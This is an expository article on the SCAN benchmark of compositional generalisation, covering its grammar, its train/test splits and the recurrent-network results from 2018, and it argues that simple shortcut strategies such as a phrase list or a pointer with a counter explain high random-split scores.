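# Shortcut solutions to SCAN, a benchmark of compositional generalisation

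## What SCAN is and what it was built to test

SCAN is a dataset of 20,910 short commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP, and "turn left" with LTURN. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) to test whether neural networks can correctly interpret new combinations of words from their training data. The name stands for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks", after an earlier set of exercises for learning machines. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) still uses one of SCAN's test sets to check a replication.

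### Composition and systematicity

Lake and Baroni begin with a made-up verb, "dax". Once a person learns what it means, she immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax" without an example of either. She already knows what "twice" does to a verb and applies it to the new one. Compositional generalisation is this ability to handle new combinations of known parts correctly by applying the rules that combine them. The definition includes the rules because a learner might also get "dax twice" right in some other way.

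The example rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that this principle is empty without a theory of what the parts are, because a dictionary that listed every sentence as a single unit with its own meaning would satisfy it. Researchers therefore tend to test for something more concrete, systematicity, which is a connection between abilities. For example, anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".

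Systematicity is the basis of a long-running argument against neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. A person who had memorised an enormous phrase book could be in that position, since she could learn any entry without the others. Because native speakers never are, they inferred that sentences must have parts that contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. They argued that thought is systematic in the same way, so mental representations must have such parts too. The neural networks of the day worked without structured symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at most be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. Later writers treated this as a challenge to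 explain how a system without operations on structured symbols could be systematic.

SCAN measures behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that much of the literature conflates the two. Correct answers are good evidence of systematic representations only if the task is hard to solve without them.

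### The grammar and the rules of interpretation

Lake and Baroni generated the commands from a phrase-structure grammar, a set of rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones. Its vocabulary has 13 words: "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The six actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN.

The simplest commands, such as "jump", "walk" or "turn left", are the primitives. A verb can take a direction, as in "jump left", and "opposite" or "around" can come before the direction, as in "jump around left". This yields 34 expressions: four bare verbs, ten with a plain direction, ten with "opposite" and ten with "around". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A full command is one phrase, or two joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910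 commands. Because the grammar has no recursion, no command joins three phrases, and the longest has nine words.

Interpretation functions turn each command into actions. In the table below, A(x) is the action sequence of x, and u is one of the four verbs. The rules for "right" mirror those for "left".

| Command | Action sequence |
|---|---|
| jump (likewise walk, look, run) | JUMP (WALK, LOOK, RUN) |
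| turn left | LTURN |
| u left | LTURN A(u) |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN A(u) |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| u around left | LTURN A(u), four times over |
| x twice | A(x) A(x) |
| x thrice | A(x) A(x) A(x) |
| x and y | A(x) A(y) |
| x after y | A(y) A(x) |

Take the command "jump opposite left after walk twice". The rules give its actions in four steps:

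1. "After" joins two phrases, "jump opposite left" and "walk twice". Its rule puts the actions of the second phrase first.
2. "Walk twice" becomes A(walk) A(walk), which is WALK WALK.
3. "Jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and then the verb's action: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. Joining the results in the order from step 1 gives WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

None of these steps requires having seen the whole command before. A learner who knows the rules and that "jump" means JUMP can interpret all 7,706 longer commands that contain the word. Every command has exactly one correct action sequence, so scoring requires no judgement.

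### The networks

The networks that Lake and Baroni tested were recurrent neural networks. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the update in the simplest version as

*h*ₜ = *g*(*U* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *W* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current item in numerical form, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the state from the previous step, *U* and *W* are matrices of weights that training adjusts, and *g* is a fixed non-linear function. The state works as a memory because it retains some information about everything the network has processed so far.

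In a simple RNN, these traces fade. *Long-short Term Memory Encoder-Decoder Attention* (Wollowski, 2024) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The flights the airline was cancelling were full", in which "were" must agree with "flights", several words back. The long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state survives each step and how much new information enters. The simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM are the three kinds of recurrent cell in the SCAN experiments.

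An encoder-decoder, or sequence-to-sequence, model uses two recurrent networks to turn one sequence into another. The encoder reads the command word by word and passes its final hidden state to the decoder, which produces actions one at a time until it emits a stop symbol. At each step, the decoder uses its previous state and the action it has just produced. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, later removed the previous action from the decoder's input to see whether SCAN requires it.

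In this basic arrangement, as Çöltekin (2025) notes in a lecture on the subject, a single vector has to hold everything about the input. Attention loosens the restriction by giving the decoder access to all the encoder's hidden states, one for each word of the command. At output step *i* the network gives each word *t* a weight αᵢₜ. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the network computes them by comparing the decoder's current state with each encoder state. It then forms a weighted average,

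*c*ᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜ *h*ₜ

and feeds this to the decoder as an extra input. When nearly all the weight falls on one word, the decoder is in effect consulting that word alone. To produce the first LTURN in the worked example, a network might put most of its weight on "left".

Lake and Baroni measured success by sequence accuracy, the share of test commands for which the whole output is correct. One wrong action among 48, or one action too many, counts as a complete failure. They tried every combination of the three cells with and without attention, one or two layers, five sizes and three levels of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They trained nearly all of these 180 architectures five times for each experiment. Each run consisted of 100,000 presentations of a command with its actions.

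### The four original splits

The meaning of a SCAN score depends on how the experimenter divides the commands between training and testing. Lake and Baroni used four splits. The random split, which some papers call "simple", trains on a randomly chosen 80% of the commands and tests on the rest. The other three are held-out splits, which keep a chosen kind of command out of training and test on it. The length split trains on action sequences of up to 22 steps and tests on those of 24 to 48 (no SCAN command takes exactly 23). The jump split trains on "jump" by itself and on every command that does not contain the word, then tests on all the longer commands that do. The "turn left" split does the same with "turn left".

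The table gives the sizes of the files, as listed in the TensorFlow dataset catalogue, and the best result Lake and Baroni obtained on each split.

| Split | Training items | Test items | Best sequence accuracy | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | LSTM, no attention |
| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% | GRU with attention |
| "Turn left" | 21,890 | 1,208 | 90.3% | GRU with attention |
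| Jump | 14,670 | 7,706 | 1.2% | LSTM with attention |

For the last two splits, Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated primitive until it made up about a tenth of the training examples, so lack of practice with "jump" itself cannot explain the 1.2% accuracy.

On the random split, the networks needed little data. Trained on 2% of the commands, a two-layer LSTM without attention, the architecture that did best across all the experiments, got about 54% of the rest right. Trained on 4%, it got about 93%. Lake and Baroni regarded this as a real success, and it is one, because most of the test commands were new to the network as wholes. But the phrases that made them up were familiar. The language has only 102 phrases, so each appears over 300 times on average in the more than 16,000 training commands. Even in the 2% condition, every phrase in the test set also occurred in the training set, eight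 times on average. The random split therefore tests whether a network can pair familiar phrases in new ways, but hardly ever whether it can build a new phrase.

The length split is harder. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, and the shorter commands used for training include both halves of it, but never together. Most of the few successes came at the shortest lengths in the test set. Lake and Baroni checked whether the networks were merely stopping too early by blocking the stop symbol until the output had reached the correct length. The best network's accuracy then rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so premature stopping explained much of its failure. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on commands of 24 actions to about 23% on those of 48.

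The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is the oddest of the results, since the two tests have the same design. Lake and Baroni trace the difference to the outputs. When the command "turn left" appears only alone in training, LTURN still occurs throughout the training data because other commands produce it. For instance, "walk left and jump left" yields LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The network therefore gets plenty of practice producing LTURN within longer sequences. The words are familiar too, because commands such as "turn opposite left" stay in the training set. In the jump split, JUMP occurs in the training data only as the whole output for the command "jump". The network never has to produce it before or after anything else during training, and at test time it almost never does so correctly.

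One could object that the jump test is unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A network that starts without any knowledge of English has little reason to assume so. Lake and Baroni partly concede this, and they tried adding some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks improved gradually, whereas a system that worked by rules should handle every use of "jump" correctly once it has enough examples to identify the word as a verb.

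People do seem to make the inference that the networks missed. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) taught volunteers to translate instructions made of nonsense words into rows of coloured circles. As in the jump split, the volunteers studied one word, "zup", only by itself and then met it in every test instruction. They saw two demonstrations of each function word. On average they got 84.3% of the new instructions right when these involved a single function, and 76.0% when they had to combine functions. (These figures exclude inattentive participants; with everyone included, accuracy was 72.0%.) No recurrent network trained on the same 14 study examples did better than 2.5%. The comparison is uneven because the adults had a lifetime of experience with language before the task, while the networks had none. Still, the result answers the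 narrower objection that seeing a word only in isolation doesn't give a learner enough information to use it in new instructions.

The splits also differ in how much systematicity they require. Vegner and colleagues grade them on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling familiar words in new combinations, if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with other sentences embedded in them. Strong systematicity means handling words in grammatical positions where the learner has never seen them. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity. They hold that the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, and that the jump split targets strong systematicity, though without embedding. The 2018 scores fit this grading fairly well, with near-perfect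 results on the random split and almost no success on the jump split. The "turn left" split fits less well, because it is built the same way as the jump split but the score on it was 90.3%.

Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks could "mix and match" pieces of commands they had seen but could not extract rules from them. A small translation experiment supported this conclusion. They trained a network on English-French sentence pairs together with 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its translation, and it then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy".

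### Shortcuts

The high scores also need interpreting, although the low ones drew most of the attention at first. In machine learning, a shortcut is a strategy that earns a high test score without the ability the test was built to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that identifies cows in photographs well until it is shown one on a beach. It fails there because it had been relying on grass, which appears in most photographs of cows.

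An ordinary test would not have exposed this. Researchers usually divide their examples at random into a training set and a test set, so the cows in the test set also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues explain that such a test cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution, because both give the right answers. Distinguishing them requires examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as the cow on the beach.

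SCAN's random split is this kind of random division. If some simple regularity in the commands serves as a shortcut, as the grass did, a network could exploit it and score 100% without having learned the rules of interpretation. A held-out split offers more protection, but only against shortcuts that fail on the held-out commands. The 90.3% on "turn left" gives some reason for caution, because training on LTURN in other commands contributed to it.

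Whether a high score on SCAN shows that a network composes has become a more pressing question as scores have risen. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) lists several families of methods that reach perfect or near-perfect results on SCAN and similar datasets. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that MIRAGE, a purpose-built system, scores 99.59% on the full task after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own examples. In the same experiments, Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, trained directly on SCAN and solved the normal split, but still failed on longer outputs and unfamiliar templates.

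Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that a network could score 100% on the random split by moving a pointer through the command and translating word by word, so a perfect score would not show that the network had learned the rules.

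## Regularities that let a network translate SCAN without composing meanings

SCAN has so few phrases that a learner could store them all, and each phrase is simple enough to translate by moving along its words and counting. Either regularity is enough for a perfect score on the random split.

### A list of 102 phrases

Each of SCAN's 20,910 commands is either one of 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after". Any given phrase, such as "jump around left twice", appears in 407 commands. It is the whole command in one, comes first in 204 (102 possible second phrases, each with two possible conjunctions), and comes second in another 204. This counts the two commands that pair the phrase with itself twice, so the total is 1 + 204 + 204 − 2 = 407.

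A random 80% of the commands therefore includes a given phrase about 326 times. The chance of missing it is below 0.2⁴⁰⁷, or less than one in 10²⁸⁴. A learner could store the action sequence of each phrase and add two rules, one that keeps the order for "and" and one that swaps it for "after". It would score 100% on the random split without learning that "twice" does the same thing to "jump" as to "walk left". It would store "jump twice" and "walk twice" as separate, unrelated entries.

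Lake and Baroni ran their best overall network on smaller samples, which lets us check this arithmetic. The middle columns below follow from the figure of 407.

| Share of commands in training | Expected commands per phrase | Expected phrases missing | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 1.7 | about 5% |
| 2% | 8.1 | 0.03 | about 54% |
| 4% | 16.3 | almost 0 | about 93% |
| 80% | 326 | 0 | 99.7% |

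In their own 1% sample, Lake and Baroni counted about four occurrences per phrase and found one test phrase missing from training. They wrote that even with this sparse coverage, the differences between training and test commands "are not dramatic".

A learner that perfectly listed the actions for each phrase in the 1% sample could translate about 97% of the test commands. The network translated 5% correctly. Part of the difficulty is that phrases rarely occur alone (only about one of the sample's 209 commands is a single phrase), so the learner has to work out from pairs which actions belong to which phrase. Four examples of each phrase were evidently too few for that.

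Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, found something similar with Transformers on an artificial two-step task. They call two fragments of input equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the result unchanged in every context in the training data. With 5,000 training examples, such swaps already linked every test item to a training item, if one shared context counted as enough evidence of equivalence. But the models needed about 20,000 examples to get all of these items right, and they learned items with more shared contexts sooner. Accuracy stayed at chance on items that no chain of swaps could link to the training data.

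The SCAN curve doesn't show whether the network was learning phrases or rules. A 1% sample contains about 116 commands with "twice", which looks like enough to learn a rule for the word, so the network's 5% accuracy at that size is some evidence against rules. But all the frequencies in the table rise together, and a network trained on only 209 distinct examples may memorise them whole.

The held-out splits are more informative because the list has gaps there. A learner with a perfect list would correctly translate only the test commands that consist entirely of phrases found in training, and one can count those commands.

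| Split | Test commands the list covers | Share | Lake and Baroni's best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,182 of 4,182 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Length | 776 of 3,920 | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | 398 of 1,208 | 32.9% | 90.3% |
| Jump | 326 of 7,706 | 4.2% | 1.2% |

On the jump split, the list includes "jump" but lacks the other 20 phrases that contain the word, so it covers only commands such as "jump and walk left". In one typical run that Lake and Baroni examined, their best overall network translated only two commands correctly, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", both of which the list covers. An attention network that Bastings and colleagues trained later averaged 12.5% on this split, more than is possible with a list.

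The match on the length split is closer but probably a coincidence. The phrases missing there are the eight that take 24 actions, such as "jump around left thrice". When Lake and Baroni prevented the network from stopping early, it got 22.8% of the 48-action commands right. Each of those commands consists of two missing phrases, so the network must have built them from smaller pieces. The "turn left" score is even further from what a list would give. A list is therefore enough to explain the random-split score, but the networks had also learned something finer than whole phrases. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) calls this kind of generalisation "fuzzy, similarity-based" and says it is enough for the random split.

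### A pointer and a counter

Bastings and colleagues observed that no phrase takes more than 24 actions, so any dependence of one action on another ends within that span. Only "after" changes the order of phrases, and it occurs at most once in a command. The rest is repetition, which a learner can handle by counting. A pointer that moves through the command and keeps count could therefore translate it.

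The command "jump opposite left after walk twice" shows how this could work. The word "after" sends the pointer to the second phrase first. "Twice" sets the counter for "walk" to two, and "opposite" sets the counter for "left" to two.

| Step | Pointer on | Repetitions left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk | 2 | WALK |
| 2 | walk | 1 | WALK |
| 3 | left | 2 | LTURN |
| 4 | left | 1 | LTURN |
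| 5 | jump | 1 | JUMP |
| 6 | end of command | 0 | stop |

For "jump around left thrice", the pointer would select "left" and then "jump" twelve times, giving 24 actions. "Jump opposite left twice" needs one count inside another, which is the deepest nesting the grammar allows. The pointer would select "left" twice and "jump" once, then repeat that sequence.

The counter is a kind of memory that a recurrent network would have to keep in its hidden state. But it records how far the translation has got, and would work the same way without access to the actions already produced. Bastings and colleagues cite work from 1998 in which simple recurrent networks learned to count symbols, so a recurrent network could realistically keep such a counter, and attention can supply the pointer.

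This account also makes sense of the gap between "turn left" and "jump". Commands such as "walk left" give a network practice in pointing at "left" to produce LTURN, and it can do the same for "turn left twice". In the jump split, it has never had to point at "jump" in the middle of a longer command. An ideal pointer would manage this anyway, because it would translate the word without regard to its neighbours. Ordinary attention offers no such guarantee, since the encoder state for a word also carries information about the words around it. (Some later architectures enforce the separation.)

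Bastings and colleagues inferred this strategy from the structure of the data and test scores. They did not trace it inside a trained network, so although it would be enough to translate SCAN commands, networks may not actually use it.

### Why earlier outputs add no information

Most networks that produce sequences choose each output in the light of the previous ones. For an input *X* and an output *Y* made up of *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, they model the probability

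*p*(*Y* | *X*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁, *X*)

Output dependency is the need for those earlier terms. *Non-Autoregressive Text Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) gives this formula alongside one for models that ignore their own outputs and condition each *y*ᵢ only on the input, the position *i* and the total length.

In SCAN the two come to the same thing. Each command has exactly one correct action sequence, so the command and the position together determine the action (and the command also determines the length). The third action of the worked example is LTURN whether or not one knows that WALK WALK came first. For any correct beginning,

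*p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁, *X*) = *p*(*y*ᵢ | *i*, *X*)

Both sides equal one for the right action and zero for every other.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, give a general measure of what a model loses by choosing its outputs independently. They prove that its distance from the true distribution, expressed as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least

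*C* = Σᵢ *H*(*y*ᵢ | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Suppose an input has two equally likely translations, "A B" and "C D". Each position is uncertain by one bit and so is the whole, which makes *C* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A model that fills the positions independently will produce the wrong mixtures "A D" and "C B" half the time. In SCAN every entropy is zero, so *C* is zero.

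Real tasks are often different. For English-to-German translation, Huang and colleagues estimate *C* at 2.50 bits. Ignoring other outputs lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.11 to 11.79. On an artificial dataset with *C* at 0.92 bits, the score fell by only 0.35 points.

In *A Study of Non-autoregressive Model for Sequence Generation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to fill in hidden outputs and measured how much of its attention went to the other outputs. This share was highest in speech recognition, lower in translation and lowest in text-to-speech. Attention weights are an indirect measure of dependence between outputs, but the ranking fits the performance of models that produce all their outputs at once. Compared with producing outputs one at a time, this raised the word error rate in speech recognition from 20.1% to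 36.2% but barely changed listeners' ratings of synthetic speech (3.79 against 3.82).

SCAN is at the extreme end of this range, so a decoder should not need its previous action as input. Bastings and colleagues found that networks without this input still scored 100% on the random split.

A task can still be hard when the input determines the whole output. Two long numbers determine their product, so *C* is zero there too, but moving a pointer is not enough to find the product's middle digits. Earlier outputs may also save work even when they add no information, for example by showing a network how far it has got. The shortcut in SCAN needs both an input that determines every action and a grammar shallow enough for simple counting to find that action.

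### Why the splits and the scores miss the difference

Experimenters who split SCAN choose which combinations of words will be new at test time, but not which computations will give the right answers. The phrase list, the pointer with its counter and the full set of interpretation rules all score 100% on the random split because they produce the same outputs.

SCAN has the same problem as the cows on grass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Raising the held-out score does not help to choose between these predictors, because they already share the top score. Splitting the data at random again doesn't help either, because every phrase will still appear in training.

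Another weakness is that test items can be equivalent to training items. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. They tested the models on sequences that were absent from training. Under random 80/20 splits, some models trained only on final results were almost perfectly accurate, but many of the test sequences computed the same thing as a training sequence. When the researchers used functions for which no two sequences were equivalent, these models' accuracy fell to zero. They argue that a test item should count as new only if it requires a new mapping from input to output.

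In SCAN, "x and y" always yields the same actions as "y after x". On the random split, about 80% of the two-phrase test commands have an equivalent of this kind in the training set. The networks' high scores nevertheless came mainly from recombining phrases. When the training set covered only 4% of commands, only about 4% of test commands had an equivalent in it, and accuracy was already 93%.

Experimenters can look for such gaps before training a network. Chang and colleagues stress that the dataset alone determines which inputs can be reached by swapping equivalent fragments. The phrase-list scores for SCAN's four splits also come from counting alone. A network's score is evidence of rule learning to the extent that it exceeds what the simpler strategies would achieve, and on the random split those strategies leave no room for a higher score.

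### Is pointing and counting a form of composition?

A defender of the networks could reply that these strategies are compositional in a modest way. The phrase list still builds the meaning of a command from the meanings of two parts and the word that joins them, although the parts are larger than words.

In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) provide formal support for this reply. They use the logician Richard Montague's definition, under which a mapping is compositional if interpreting a combination gives the same result as combining the interpretations. They consider finite-state transducers that read an input once, from left to right, and write output as they go, with at most one possible move at each step. These machines satisfy the definition if each symbol's representation records what the machine would do on reading it in every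 possible state. SCAN is finite, so such a machine can translate it, and Valvoda and colleagues calculate that it needs 7,728 states.

Applied in this way, the definition excludes very little, because a machine of the same kind could translate a finite dataset that paired commands with actions at random. Hupkes and colleagues' dictionary of whole sentences raises the same problem, because almost anything is compositional if the parts can be chosen freely.

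Asking how much composition a strategy involves is more useful than asking whether it is compositional at all. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) defines a measure of how complex a composition is. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) links compositionality to the simplicity of the function that assigns meanings. Reusable components make that function simpler because it defines each one only once.

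By this standard the list does badly. SCAN's interpretation rules amount to 20 equations, while the list has 102 entries and two ordering rules. The equations define "twice" once, whereas 34 of the list's entries contain it. A new verb would need one new equation but 21 new entries in the list. The jump split exposes this difference, which was also the point of Lake and Baroni's "dax" example.

Another result from Valvoda and colleagues suggests that the networks find some compact description of SCAN. On randomly generated transducers, their networks generally learned the mapping only if training included about 400 examples of each transition between states. SCAN's roughly 20,000 commands are far too few to provide that many examples of each transition in its transducer, yet the networks learned the random split almost perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues point out that a very small grammar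 generates SCAN. This is evidence against the networks memorising the transducer transition by transition, but it doesn't show which shorter description they found, because a list of 102 phrases is also compact.

The pointer and counter are harder to dismiss as a shortcut. If the counter handles "twice" the same way whatever the pointer is on, the strategy will translate "jump twice" correctly after learning "jump" alone. It then works much like the rule for "twice", and it seems fair to call it composition. If the network has instead learned a separate count for each verb or phrase, it is closer to the list. Bastings and colleagues wrote that their simple models "do not use composition in any interesting way", which does not rule out this simple kind. Success on the random split cannot establish even simple composition, because the list passes that split too.

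Researchers disagree about how far behaviour can establish compositionality. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats compositionality as inferred from behaviour, because it explains the generalisations a learner makes. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* also calls for evidence at the level of the grammar. On either view, a simpler strategy must not produce the same behaviour. A command such as "jump twice twice" would be a good test, since a learner must apply "twice" to the result of applying it once. SCAN's grammar excludes such commands, so no split of the dataset can test for that ability.

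## The 2018 experiment: a decoder that cannot see its own output

Bastings and colleagues tested whether a network can translate SCAN commands without knowing which actions it has already produced. They cut the connections that carry each action back into the decoder, and the networks still scored 100% on the random split.

### The two connections

In their ordinary attention networks, the decoder updates its hidden state at step *i* by

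*s*ᵢ = *f*(*e*(*y*ᵢ₋₁), *c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *f* is the recurrent cell and *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous state. The weighted average of encoder states, *c*ᵢ, brings in the words that the network is attending to. The remaining term, *e*(*y*ᵢ₋₁), is the embedding of the previous action, a list of 64 numbers that represents it. The decoder then combines the previous action, the attended words and its new state,

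*t*ᵢ = *W*₁ *e*(*y*ᵢ₋₁) + *W*₂ *c*ᵢ + *W*₃ *s*ᵢ

where the *W*s are learned weights, and multiplies the result by one more matrix to get a score for each possible action.

The previous action appears in both equations, so Bastings and colleagues removed it from both. This leaves

*s*ᵢ = *f*(*c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

*t*ᵢ = *W*₂ *c*ᵢ + *W*₃ *s*ᵢ

They label networks with this severed decoder "-Dep", for the missing dependency.

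A decoder that cannot see its own output can still count repetitions, because it keeps its hidden state. Given "jump twice", it can attend to "jump", produce JUMP and update its state to record that one repetition is done. At the second step, this state keeps the attention on "jump", and the decoder produces JUMP again. It then updates its state once more, which leads it to produce the stop symbol at the third step.

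The decoder's state may still contain information about earlier output, even though that output is no longer fed back directly. Each action depends only on *c*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ, and *s*ᵢ carries over to the next step. Every SCAN command has one correct translation, so if the state tracks the decoder's position in that translation, the network could infer the action it has just produced.

How far a hidden state can count depends on the type of cell. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that an LSTM can easily count without limit, whereas a GRU or a standard simple RNN cannot if its numbers have finite precision. SCAN's counts are small (no command takes more than 48 actions), so this limit shouldn't prevent any of the three cells from translating SCAN commands.

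### Training and early stopping

Bastings and colleagues trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs without attention, with attention, and with attention plus a decoder that could not see its own output. They used 256 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.2, and averaged every score over three runs. Lake and Baroni had instead searched through 180 architectures.

The two studies also differ in when training stops. Lake and Baroni gave every network 100,000 presentations, or about six passes through the data on the random split. Bastings and colleagues objected that a fixed schedule can miss the point when a network performs best. They set aside 10% of the training examples as a validation set and used sequence accuracy on it to decide when to stop, a method called early stopping.

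The weakest networks did much better under the new procedure. On the random split, Lake and Baroni's best simple RNN without attention got less than 1.5% of the commands right, and their simple RNNs with attention averaged 59.7%. The corresponding figures in the later study are 75.6% and 100.0%. Early stopping may not be the reason, because Bastings and colleagues also changed the optimisation method and trained on batches of 32 examples instead of one at a time. But changing the training procedure can move scores by tens of percentage points, which matters when comparing severed and intact networks whose scores differ by less.

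Early stopping also has a weakness on the held-out splits, because the validation set comes from the training data. In the jump split, it contains no command such as "jump twice". A network can score nearly 100% on it whether or not it will do well on the test, so the stopping point is close to arbitrary with respect to test performance. For this reason, Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, called SCAN "unsuitable for validation-set tuning" and went back to 100,000 training samples. Baroni was also an author of both 2018 studies.

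The stopping point can have a large effect on scores. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, examined this on COGS, a dataset of English sentences that a network must translate into logical formulas. The original Transformer baseline scored 35% on COGS's test of new combinations, and 65% when they switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. Recurrent networks on SCAN may be less sensitive, but some of the differences on the held-out splits could come from the stopping point. The random split doesn't have this problem, since its validation and test sets are alike.

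### Results on the four splits

The table gives the mean sequence accuracy of all nine networks, in per cent, with the spread across runs.

| Network | Random | "Turn left" | Length | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, no attention | 75.6 ± 5.4 | 26.7 ± 12.8 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, no attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 53.4 ± 11.7 | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| LSTM, no attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 56.5 ± 0.8 | 10.1 ± 2.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
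| RNN, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 81.1 ± 14.7 | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 1.2 |
| RNN, attention, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 92.0 ± 5.8 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 2.7 ± 1.7 |
| GRU, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 59.1 ± 16.8 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.5 ± 6.6 |
| GRU, attention, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 90.8 ± 3.6 | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| LSTM, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 16.8 | 15.6 ± 1.6 | 9.7 ± 2.9 |
| LSTM, attention, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 57.6 ± 3.8 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

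The random split gives the cleanest result. All six attention networks scored 100.0%, severed or not, with no variation between runs.

On the length split, every network stayed below 20%, and severing the decoder from its earlier outputs changed the score by about three points at most, so memory for those outputs seems to have little to do with the difficulty. Csordás and colleagues point out that about 80% of the test commands contain compositions missing from training, which agrees with the share that a list of known phrases fails to cover. Deciding when to stop is a separate obstacle. Their best Transformers scored 20% when training sequences had the usual limit of 22 actions, but one variant reached 100% once training included sequences of up to 26.

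On "turn left", severing raised the RNN from 81.1% to 92.0% and the GRU from 59.1% to 90.8%, but lowered the LSTM from 83.8% to 57.6%. These differences are uncertain because there were only three runs. The RNN's gain is smaller than the spread of the intact RNN's scores. The GRU's gain is about twice the spread of the intact GRU's scores, and the LSTM's loss is about one and a half times the spread of the intact LSTM's scores.

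Bastings and colleagues put the LSTM results in an appendix, where they are easy to overlook. In the main text, they write that the severed models obtain the highest scores on "turn left", which is true of the RNN and the GRU. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, reprinted only the two GRU rows as baselines, and *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees* (2020) lists the same pair. Both tables therefore show severing adding over 30 points on "turn left" but omit the LSTM, whose score it lowered by 26 points.

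On the jump split, severing lowered the GRU's accuracy from 12.5% to 0.7% and the LSTM's from 9.7% to 0.8%. The RNN appears to gain slightly, from 1.9% to 2.7%, but another table in the appendix lists the intact RNN at 3.5% on the same test, so it is unclear whether severing raised or lowered its accuracy.

### Do simpler decoders generalise better?

Bastings and colleagues made two predictions before reporting these results. One was that attention always helps on SCAN. In their experiments, it raised the score in every comparison except the GRU on the random split, where the score was 100% with or without attention.

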